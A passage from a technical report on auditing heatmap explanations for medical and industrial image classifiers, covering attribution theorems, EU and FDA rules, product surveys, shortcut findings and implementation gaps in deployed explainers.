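An example with one feature shows why. The feature, x, is the darkness of the ruler, which is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. One model always gives a score of 0.1. Another gives 0.1 at x = 0, rises steadily to 0.7 at x = 0.5, and falls steadily back to 0.1 at x = 1. Each model's score is the same at x = 0 and x = 1, so an explainer that satisfies completeness must give the ruler a value of zero in both cases. But fading the ruler in the photograph by 5% raises the second model's score by 0.06 and leaves the first model's score unchanged.

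The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of small changes the auditor is asking about, as a black image usually does. The possible models must also include piecewise linear functions whose slope can change away from the photograph, as ordinary neural networks do. If the auditor knew the model was linear, the heatmap would describe it exactly.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might still be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. They sampled pixels and checked whether the heatmaps showed how the output would respond when a pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, as did three methods the theorem doesn't cover: plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. On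 tabular data, those three sometimes did much better. A pixel is a far smaller feature than a ruler, so the experiment is weak evidence about patches, although the paper extends the theorem to groups of features.

Some methods do come with guarantees. The plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the auditor can query the model repeatedly, if there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. In the paper's example, the auditor tests whether changing a ten-pixel watermark by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. For one feature, the paper's formula gives the same detection rate with only five queries, because the number needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. An auditor can use fewer queries by fading a whole object, such as a ruler, as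 one feature, but then learns only about that kind of change.

Bilodeau and colleagues allow complicated models, but a related theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper also proves a positive result for explanations that give values to groups of features. In the four-patch image, giving 0.6 to the lesion and ruler as a group and 0.2 to C predicts the drop exactly whenever the tester removes whole groups. But the group's value doesn't show that the ruler alone could maintain most of the score.

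*Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. This is a little unfair, since they recommend defining the task precisely and querying the model directly.

Integrated gradients divides up the difference in score between a photograph and a baseline, and the theorem doesn't show that it does this badly. But the method was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. If a vendor claims in its manual that the method shows how the score would respond to changes in the red area, it needs evidence from tests of those changes.

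### The German security office and the case for standard metrics

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) doubts that post-hoc explanation methods can be used securely and reliably in official assessment procedures and digital consumer protection. Its paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (January 2025) accepts that these methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models. The paper is partly for experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act.

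According to a summary by the industry network Silicon Saxony (2025), the paper's concerns include manipulation and disagreement between explainers. Benchmarks on research models support the concern about disagreement. A provider that controls both the model and the explainer can manipulate the explanations so that they mislead.

These doubts apply most directly when an assessor uses a heatmap as evidence that a model is sound. They are also a reason to test heatmaps before relying on them, which private organisations may be able to start doing sooner than regulators. A hospital choosing between two products, an insurer covering diagnostic errors and a certification body all need comparable results. A standard protocol would help by fixing the metrics, fills and controls beforehand. Buyers can also negotiate for more access. For example, a hospital could make a supervised scrambling test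 a condition of purchase so that it doesn't have to rely on the product's outputs alone.

The main risk is that vendors will tune their heatmaps to whatever metric buyers use to choose a product, much as Fake-CAM exploits average drop. A private standard is therefore easier to defend if it prescribes the tests and the report format, and leaves any pass mark to the contract for a particular use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

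Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can "interpret a system's output". *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls the Act's transparency requirements vague because it's unclear how much explanation is sufficient. Article 13 doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other method, and sets no minimum score for faithfulness.

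Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and remote face recognition. It doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient couldn't normally use it to demand an explanation from the clinic with the skin software. A heatmap might form part of the deployer's answer, but it wouldn't explain how staff used the result. Article 86 has no numerical threshold either.

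*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), written for the Austrian social affairs ministry, examines this right together with EU data protection law. A companion guide, *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, 2025), covers how companies should respond to requests.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

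| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | High-risk products under the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Most uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026, by the general rule |

The date for Article 86 is less certain than the table suggests. The amendment doesn't change that article, and the current text of Article 113 still sets 2 August 2026 as the date for every provision it doesn't list as an exception. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

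The Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can limit particular requirements for products such as medical devices where other EU law protects people equally well. The wafer classifiers would probably not be high-risk, since under the amendment AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component.

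The amendment also strengthens officials' access to AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers cover only the systems the Office supervises directly, so they don't give every outside auditor a right to a vendor's weights.

Even with full access, an auditor would have no agreed legal test for explanations. Fresz and colleagues reviewed several areas of European and German law and found that each requires explanations to have different properties. Someone refused a loan needs reasons for that decision, for example, while product safety may require an account of the whole model. They conclude that current methods don't fully meet these needs, especially for faithfulness and for showing how confident one can be in an explanation. They decline to propose validation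 requirements because researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate these properties.

### ISO and FDA guidance

Fresz and colleagues hoped that standards such as ISO/IEC TS 6254, then a draft, would supply some of the missing detail. ISO published the final version in September 2025 and describes it as guidance on which approaches to explainability suit the aims of different groups, including developers, policymakers and users, at each stage of a system's life (ISO, 2025). The description mentions no numerical threshold, so citing the document does not show that a vendor's heatmaps reached any particular level of faithfulness.

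In June 2024, the US FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The principles recommend giving users clear information about a device's purpose, performance and limitations and, where available, the logic behind its results. They aren't binding and set no minimum score for explanations. The scorecard that FDA researchers proposed isn't a regulation and doesn't set a minimum score either.

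## Explanation gaps found in image systems

Neither EU nor US rules set a minimum score for explanations, so vendors largely decide what, if anything, to show. Surveys and audits have found four kinds of gap.

| Gap | What it would look like in the skin software | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The screen shows "refer" and nothing else | Surveys of products |
| A location without a reason | A red patch covers the mole, but doesn't show whether colour, border or size mattered | Surveys of products |
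| A convincing heatmap that doesn't match the model | The red patch covers the mole, but the model used the ruler | Research models |
| An accurate explanation that exposes a shortcut | The red patch covers the ruler, and the model did use it | Research models and two phone apps |

In the last case, the explanation is correct but the model is faulty. This case still belongs in an audit of explanations because the model's accuracy figures may not reveal the fault.

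### Products that give no explanation

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) give the most detailed count in *The clinician-AI interface*. They read the public summaries of 140 FDA clearances, granted between January 2016 and October 2023, for AI software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. The clearances covered 104 products, since some had more than one.

Triage tools made up 59% of the surveyed products, including all 14 for bleeding in the brain. These tools flag suspicious scans so that a clinician reads them sooner, but they don't mark where the problem is. Across the survey, products most often gave no explanation. The next most common approach was localisation, such as a box or a heatmap. Five products described a finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases from its training data. No product used counterfactual images.

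US device categories explain much of this result. A product cleared as a triage tool doesn't mark the image, and the main study required for clearance measures the software's accuracy without a clinician. European device rules don't require explainable models either, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*.

A missing explanation probably matters less in triage than in diagnosis, because a clinician still reads every scan. But a scan that the software fails to flag may wait longer, and nobody can see why it wasn't flagged.

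The count is now old, and the share of products without an explanation may have changed. The FDA's list had grown to 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that most entries date from 2023 or later. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,016 authorisations by clinical and technical features and found that measuring things in images was the most common use. A newer count of explanation types doesn't seem to be available.

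Published studies of medical AI often leave explanations out too. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, and 15 didn't mention explainability. Three used explanations only during development, and two showed them to clinicians. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them. Explanations may be more common in radiology research as a whole. Pertuz and colleagues cite a survey that found some form of explanation in 37% of diagnostic studies.

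### A location without a reason

McNamara and colleagues point out that a box or heatmap shows the "where" behind a prediction, while other explanations also give some of the "why" or "what". For example, software might describe a lesion as round or estimate its size as 2 cm. From their counts, at most 11 of the 104 products offered anything beyond a location.

A faithfulness test can't detect when a heatmap fails to show which feature the model used. Covering a mole removes its colour, border and size together, so a heatmap over the mole can have an excellent deletion area whichever of these the model used. Skin images are hard to explain with heatmaps because several features occupy the same pixels, and others, such as the colour of the lighting, cover the whole picture.

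In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians rated explanations that used text, pictures or both. They preferred a box combined with a written report, rating it highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

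A written explanation can also misstate why the model made its diagnosis. If a report says that an irregular border led to the diagnosis, an auditor can smooth the border in the image and see whether the model's score for that diagnosis falls. Without such a test, the explanation may only describe what a dermatologist would expect to read.

Shallow explanations are also common in research systems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, which weren't limited to images. Hoffman graded explanations on seven levels, from surface features up to systems that let users explore and adapt them. Most systems were at the lower levels.

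### Convincing heatmaps that don't match the model

The direct evidence for this gap comes from research models. For example, the two wafer classifiers were accurate, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps did no better than a random order in deletion tests.

The available evidence on products mostly shows whether vendors have published any checks. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe, all in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. The researchers used vendors' web pages, open-access papers and entries in the EU's device database to score each product on 55 questions. An answer earned 1 point if the information was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing.

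| Product | What it reads | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|
| Vara | Mammograms | 60.9% |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR | Chest X-rays | 56.4% |
| Us2.v1 | Heart ultrasound | 52.7% |
| Median of all 14 | | 29.1% |
| QP Prostate | Prostate MRI | 9.1% |
| SenseCare Chest DR Pro | Chest X-rays | 8.2% |
| SenseCare Lung Pro | Chest CT | 6.4% |

These figures measure openness in general, and most of the questions concern matters other than explanations, such as training data and patient consent. Six products explained their outputs to users, but only one, the mammography product Transpara, had a published analysis of whether its explanation marked the right place. No vendor said how a third party could audit its software.

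Even Transpara's analysis, as Fehr and colleagues describe it, concerns whether the explanation located the disease. That is a test of plausibility, not faithfulness.

*PulmoX-Net*, a study of a research model for chest X-rays, reports seemingly reassuring results from a clinician review of 100 heatmaps. The clinicians found that 95% of the heatmaps matched the expected abnormality completely or partly, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They also noticed attention to image artefacts in 9%. All 100 heatmaps came from correct classifications, so the review doesn't show how plausible the heatmaps look when the model is wrong. The ratings also can't show whether the artefacts influenced the model or only the explainer.

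One researcher assigned the European scores, spending at most ten minutes on each vendor's website and using documents available in January 2023. Vendors may have given more information to regulators or customers. A high score doesn't mean the information is correct.

Newer surveys don't score explanations, but they suggest that documentation is still thin. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that complete sensitivity and specificity figures were disclosed for fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported bias assessment for 91.3% of devices. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence for 173 certified products in Europe, sorting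 papers by whether they studied accuracy, clinical effects or economic impact. Since many vendors don't publish basic accuracy figures, the lack of published faithfulness scores is unsurprising.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays and CT scans

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported research models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such models learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own in the same way (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). One training set combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut.

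The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The researchers trained generative networks to make X-rays from one group look like those from the other. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

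The researchers then tested these features directly. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the model's output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of an image, which imitated a difference in how patients were positioned, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. These tests are much stronger evidence than heatmaps alone because they show that the model responded to the highlighted features.

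Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut, because the difference in patient positioning appeared in both of the study's datasets. A model could use it and still do well on new images. The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that differences in image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset. It found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but those datasets may still contain others. One of them, BIMCV, supplied the COVID-19 images for the Spanish dataset in the 2020 study, and models trained on that Spanish dataset also did poorly on images from elsewhere.

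Wong, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Insights into Data through Model Behaviour*, used explanations to audit the data instead of a finished model. They trained a trial model on a medical dataset, ran an explainer called GSInquire on the same data, and examined the image features that the explainer identified as critical. They did this for two public collections of CT scans, one on scarring of the lungs and one on COVID-19. The audit found four faults:

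- Incorrect calibration data changed the range of brightness values, and the model used that range to make predictions.
- Someone had added artificial padding around images during preparation.
- Some scans contained circular artefacts.
- The table under the patient was visible.

After correcting these problems, the group built new models that it says performed significantly better and used relevant signs in the lungs. The paper gives no before-and-after figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It calls its explanations "quantitative" but reports no deletion area or other measure of their quality. Wong had also helped to develop GSInquire. The padding and tables are still convincing findings, because anyone can confirm that they are in the images and have no medical meaning. It is less certain that the trial models relied on them as heavily as the explainer indicated.

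### An audit of five skin classifiers

Products can rely on shortcuts too. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a study of a certified melanoma classifier in which surgical ink on the skin reduced specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. False alarms therefore rose from about 16 to 54 per 100 harmless lesions. A tester who already suspects ink can find this shortcut by comparing photographs with and without it, but a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find.

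DeGrave and colleagues tried to audit the inference processes of five skin classifiers. Their work later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

| System | What it is |
|---|---|
| Scanoma | A phone app for consumers |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | A phone app for consumers |
| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic model; a later version has European approval |
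| DeepDerm | A reproduction of a well-known academic model |
| SIIM-ISIC | A smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition |

Only the two apps were audited as products. The researchers extracted both models from the apps' Android installation files, so they did not need a special agreement to obtain the weights. The developers of some other prominent systems refused to share theirs. The researchers used a uniform method to crop and resize photographs for the audit, so their results may not fully match what users of the apps would see.

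Two image generators were trained for each system, one on 20,260 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for skin, and the other on 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator learned to make small, realistic changes that moved the classifier's output to a chosen level. For every original photograph, it produced two counterfactuals, one classified as benign and one as malignant. Comparing the two with each other, instead of with the original, protects against changes that the generator makes to every image. Training one generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor.

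Two dermatologists then examined hundreds of pairs for each classifier and each set of photographs, without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. If the images labeled malignant had darker lesions in most pairs, for example, the researchers concluded that the classifier used darkness as a sign of melanoma.

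Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every system, and it nearly always pushed the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's diagnosis. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which were not in its training data. Several systems also used the number of colours in the lesion and irregular pigment networks, as dermatologists do.

The systems also responded to the skin around the lesion. More textured skin shifted Scanoma's and ModelDerm's predictions towards benign. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin shifted the systems' predictions towards malignant, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. Darker skin can't be distinguished from dimmer lighting in the generated images, so they don't prove that the systems treat patients differently because of skin tone, but it would be a problem if predictions depended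 on either skin tone or lighting.

Some of these background features may be legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. Brown spots can indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can reveal where on the body the lesion is. The overall colour of the photograph is much harder to defend as evidence. Pinker images shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant.

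The researchers checked the colour result without using the generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a formula and recorded each classifier's new output. The outputs changed in the directions the counterfactuals had indicated, and the largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm. This strongly supports the colour result. The other features had no equivalent test because no reliable method could add or remove a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else.

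The audit also doesn't rank the features by importance. Dermatologists noticed a feature more often if it was common in the photographs, easy for the generator to change and easy to see. A subtle change with a large effect on the score could have gone unrecorded.

Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* used generated images to study classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that could predict a patient's race from an X-ray. A developer ran the study on research classifiers, so it doesn't add to the evidence on products.

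### Testing counterfactual audits against known answers

Counterfactual audits, like heatmaps, can misrepresent a model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a generated change may reflect what the generator learned about realistic images instead of the classifier's decision. DeGrave's group reduced this risk by comparing opposing pairs and by retraining some generators, which changed the same features again. But they had no classifier whose basis for decisions they already knew.

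In a related method, Rahman and colleagues used a generator with seven controls, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma, such as irregular pigmentation or a blue-whitish veil. The auditor turns up one control while holding the others fixed and records how the classifier's score changes. To test the method against known answers, the researchers trained classifiers to detect a single sign and checked whether the audit identified that sign.

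The audit at first failed the pass rule the researchers had set in advance, because it didn't identify the veil classifier's target in any of four settings. They traced the failure to the test data, in which almost no image had a clear veil. The "high veil" and "low veil" training images therefore differed more in their blood vessels than in their veils, and the classifier had probably learned to detect the vessels. The researchers then built 16 new classifiers, covering four signs, from pairs of images that differed in one sign and matched closely on the other six. The audit identified the target of all 16, and of 12 more classifiers whose labels came from a separately trained model.

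TCAV, the concept method that did best in the shortcut experiment by Adebayo and Muelly's team, identified 11 of the 16. But it also found concepts in a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, which could have learned nothing reliable about melanoma. TCAV's largest effect for this classifier was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. The counterfactual audit's was 47%, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the range of the classifiers' outputs. An auditor using either method therefore needs classifiers trained on shuffled labels for comparison, since a statistically significant effect isn't enough.

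One result held up well against a baseline of 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score of all 21 classifiers trained on two large collections, by about four times the baseline effect. This fits the audit of the five skin systems, where pigment was also important. But the control increased the appearance of a veil more than it increased pigmentation, so the classifiers may have been responding partly to the veil. All these classifiers were research models, and the generated images were only 128 by 128 pixels.

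### How few audits cover products

None of these studies reports a faithfulness score for a heatmap that a product shows its users. The surveys in the United States and Europe relied on documents, and the skin audit tested two apps with its own counterfactual images. Published scores for products' own explanations seem extremely rare and may not exist. Lago and colleagues still describe a lack of techniques for evaluating explanations.

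The share of products that show misleading heatmaps is unknown. Even for shortcuts, two apps are too few to show much about the market. Both responded to the darkness of the surrounding skin, but if they had been a random sample of all skin apps, the 95% confidence interval for the share that do so would run from about 16% to 100%. They weren't a random sample, because the researchers could audit only systems whose weights they could obtain. Studies that find a fault may also be easier to publish.

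Vendors that publish no scores may still have tested their explanations and shared the results only with regulators or customers. A hospital can ask for any results before it buys a system.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from medicine. The wafer study comes from industrial inspection, but it didn't test a product either. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that their procedure could work for face recognition, driving and industrial monitoring, with suitable experts in place of dermatologists. Photographs of faces or roads contain different shortcuts from skin images and X-rays, so findings about medical software can't be used to estimate how common these gaps are in other products.

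## Implementation gaps between a method and its deployed version

An explainer with good published results can produce different explanations in a vendor's product. The product's software crops the photograph, selects a class and a layer, enlarges a coarse grid of scores and adds colours, and any of these steps can differ from the version that researchers tested. The evidence for such differences comes from research models and synthetic tests, apart from a phone app that researchers built and a fraud-detection system that doesn't handle images.

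### From the model to the screen

Cropping an image before it reaches the model can cause the heatmap to be displayed in the wrong place. Suppose a clinic's photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 750 high, and the model accepts only square images. The software cuts 125 pixels from the left and right, shrinks the remaining square and computes a heatmap. If it then stretches that heatmap across the whole photograph, the highlighted areas move outwards, by up to 125 pixels at the edges. A red patch that should mark a lesion could land on the ruler beside it. Tests on the square image would not reveal this error.

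The software must also specify which output the explainer should explain. A displayed recommendation to "refer" may depend on the combined probability of several cancers, while the heatmap explains only the most likely cancer. Libraries differ in the score they explain. The R package innsight explains raw class values by default instead of probabilities, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

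Grad-CAM also requires a choice of layer. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested several layers on brain scans. In all but one task, heatmaps from the earliest layers had less of their mass in the target region than those from later layers. On the wafers, however, the last layer was probably too coarse to show the defects. A vendor who switches layers to get a sharper heatmap therefore needs to repeat the faithfulness tests.

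The method used to enlarge a heatmap and the display threshold together determine how much of the image is coloured red. A 7 by 7 heatmap on a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide. If only one cell has a nonzero value, bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the heatmap, turns it into a peak that fades across the neighbouring cells. Colouring everything above half the maximum then marks an area of about 0.6 cells, while colouring everything above a tenth of the maximum marks about 2.7 cells.

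Some systems add a written description to the heatmap. *XEdgeAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) presents a phone app for inspecting power lines and pylons in which GPT-4 Vision, a language model, describes the heatmap. GPT-4 Vision receives only pictures and has no access to the inspection model's computation, so its description could be misleading even when the heatmap is faithful. A deletion test would not detect this error.

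### A nearly empty heatmap in full colour

Display software often scales the colours separately for each image, as innsight does by default. The strongest value in every heatmap then gets the strongest colour, however small it is. Suppose that integrated gradients produces these values for two skin photographs:

| Patch | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Either one, divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
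| Lesion | 0.4 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Ruler | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| Background C | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Background D | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Both heatmaps show the lesion in the same bright red. But integrated gradients values add up to the change in score from the baseline, which is 1.0 for the first photograph and 0.01 for the second. On a fixed scale with full red at 0.4, the second heatmap would look blank.

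Deletion and insertion can't detect this fault because scaling doesn't change the order of the patches. Infidelity can, if the tester computes it from the displayed values.

A fixed scale can also mislead, because small values don't always mean weak evidence. In a model with two possible answers, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the raw output multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.001 at 0.999, so a very confident diagnosis could have a gradient heatmap 250 times fainter than an uncertain one. The vendor can keep the scaling but print the unscaled maximum beside the picture, and an auditor can run deletion tests on the faintest heatmaps.

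### When the model changes but the validation doesn't

Vendors update their models and often compress them to run on phones or cameras. Pruning compresses a model by removing weights, and quantisation does so by storing each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that compressed models can keep nearly the same overall accuracy while behaving very differently on a small subset of images.

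Heatmaps can change much more widely. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) quantised five convolutional networks trained on two simple tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. They measured the overlap (IoU) between the top 20% of pixels in each heatmap before and after quantisation. Two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.11.

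| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.882 | 0.778 | 0.692 | 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.641 | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.473 | 0.426 | 0.143 | 0.128 |

EfficientNet-B0 kept competitive accuracy at 8 bits, but its LIME heatmaps overlapped with the original network's little more than random ones would. The two networks with the largest changes are compact designs that developers choose for small devices. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same network can also differ. DenseNet161's high overlap suggests that random sampling isn't the main cause of the changes, but repeating LIME on each original network would show whether it is.

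Averages can also hide a few badly affected images. At 8 bits, DenseNet161's Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.977 with the originals (standard deviation 0.147). This could happen if about 2% of the heatmaps lost all resemblance to the originals and the rest didn't change.

A changed heatmap isn't necessarily wrong, because the compressed model may use different evidence. Checking this requires measuring faithfulness on the compressed model itself. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) did so in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, testing Grad-CAM on chest X-rays and skin lesions after removing up to 95% of the weights by four methods. With SNIP and GraSP, two of the methods, the heatmaps moved away from the originals but AOPC stayed fairly steady, which means the new heatmaps still marked regions that affected the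 score.

L1 pruning, which removes the smallest weights, worked well up to a point and then failed abruptly. At 95% pruning, between 99% and 100% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the original networks. Some of the heatmaps were weak or diffuse, but per-image scaling could still display them in full colour. Accuracy also collapsed, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably stop such a model from shipping. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the pruning rule, because the researchers trained the networks after SNIP and GraSP pruning but not after L1 pruning.

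Accuracy generally fell first for rare diseases, but their heatmaps didn't consistently deteriorate before those of common ones. An auditor therefore can't find the worst heatmaps by checking only rare classes.

Pruning a model can even improve an explainer's score on a removal test. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 70% of a ResNet-18's weights and retraining it barely changed its accuracy, from 84.2% to 84.0%. On the ROAD removal test, plain gradients improved most at 20% pruning and integrated gradients at 50% to 70%. The study covers only one network and ten classes of photographs, but it shows that the effect of pruning depends on the explainer as well as the model.

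The power-line app relies on an explainer validated on an earlier version of its model. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten explainers on their base model and chose RISE, which had the best deletion area (0.123) and insertion area (0.691). They then retrained the model on corrected labels, reduced its weights to 8 bits and pruned a tenth of the channels in each convolutional layer. They argue that RISE suits this process because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. RISE can therefore still run on the phone, but the two scores were measured on the base model. They used RISE again for a second dataset, of electrical substations, without repeating the comparison.

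### The same method in different libraries

Two libraries can implement the same explainer differently. The innsight paper tested this on 1,600 small, untrained networks, comparing its results with those of five Python packages. Most agreed to within 0.000001, which is about the rounding error to expect. The larger differences came from specific choices:

- For integrated gradients, the package deeplift samples the middle of each step along the path, while innsight samples the end.
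- For DeepSHAP, the package shap treats max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several values, differently from innsight and Captum.
- For one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, innvestigate handles the networks' constant terms differently.

An implementation can sample the gradient at the middle or the end of each step, and this choice affects the total attribution. For example, if the score is x² and x goes from 0 to 1, the correct total is 1. With ten steps, sampling at the middle gives exactly 1, while sampling at the end gives 1.10. With 100 steps, sampling at the end gives 1.01. The choice matters little if the vendor uses enough steps, but a phone app may use few to save time. The comparison of libraries covered shallow networks and didn't include Grad-CAM, so it isn't evidence of how closely libraries agree on the heatmaps that products use most.

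Libraries also contain ordinary bugs. In *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirm that a faulty tie-break rule sometimes produced incorrect explanations when the vote among a random forest's decision trees was tied. A similar bug in an image explainer could go unnoticed for a long time, since few users know what the correct heatmap looks like.

In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) sorted 663 Stack Overflow questions about explanation tools into seven kinds of problem. The most common were fitting a tool to a model and disagreement between explanations. Most of the questions concerned LIME and SHAP. They are records of users' difficulties, not confirmed bugs, and they leave out the faults that matter most here, because a developer who gets a plausible but wrong heatmap has no reason to ask for help.

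### The same problem in the metrics

Metric software has settings and variants too. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus, an open-source toolkit that computes faithfulness, stability and compactness metrics. *Captum* (2020) describes a library that is mainly for producing explanations but also computes infidelity and maximum sensitivity. With any toolkit, the auditor should check these settings before accepting the defaults:

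- the fill;
- the number of features removed together;
- the number of random samples and the seed;
- the size of the image changes in a stability test;
- whether the software rescales the heatmap or discards its signs.

In the four-patch image, changing the number of features removed together was enough to reverse a ranking.

Metrics with the same name can have different formulas. Heatmap 1 in the four-patch example has an AOPC of 0.44 by the original definition. Khalid and colleagues divide each drop by the original score and leave out the step before any removal, which would give 0.61. Suwal and colleagues calculate AOPC from a removal curve that tracks accuracy instead of the score for one image. An auditor can't compare values from these three versions.

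Some published formulas don't measure what their descriptions claim. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, present a toolkit from the company AryaXAI. For data in tables, they define faithfulness as

faithfulness = average over features of |change in score| · |heatmap value|

Applied to single patches in the four-patch image, this gives 0.010 for heatmap 1 and 0.015 for heatmap 2. Doubling every value in heatmap 1 adds no information but raises its result to 0.020, above heatmap 2's. The toolkit's "monotonicity" formula only checks whether neighbouring heatmap values have the same sign, so any heatmap with only positive values gets a perfect result, whatever the model does. The paper also describes high sufficiency as good, but its formula gives low values when the selected features suffice. The software may not match the printed formulas, which is another reason to test it.

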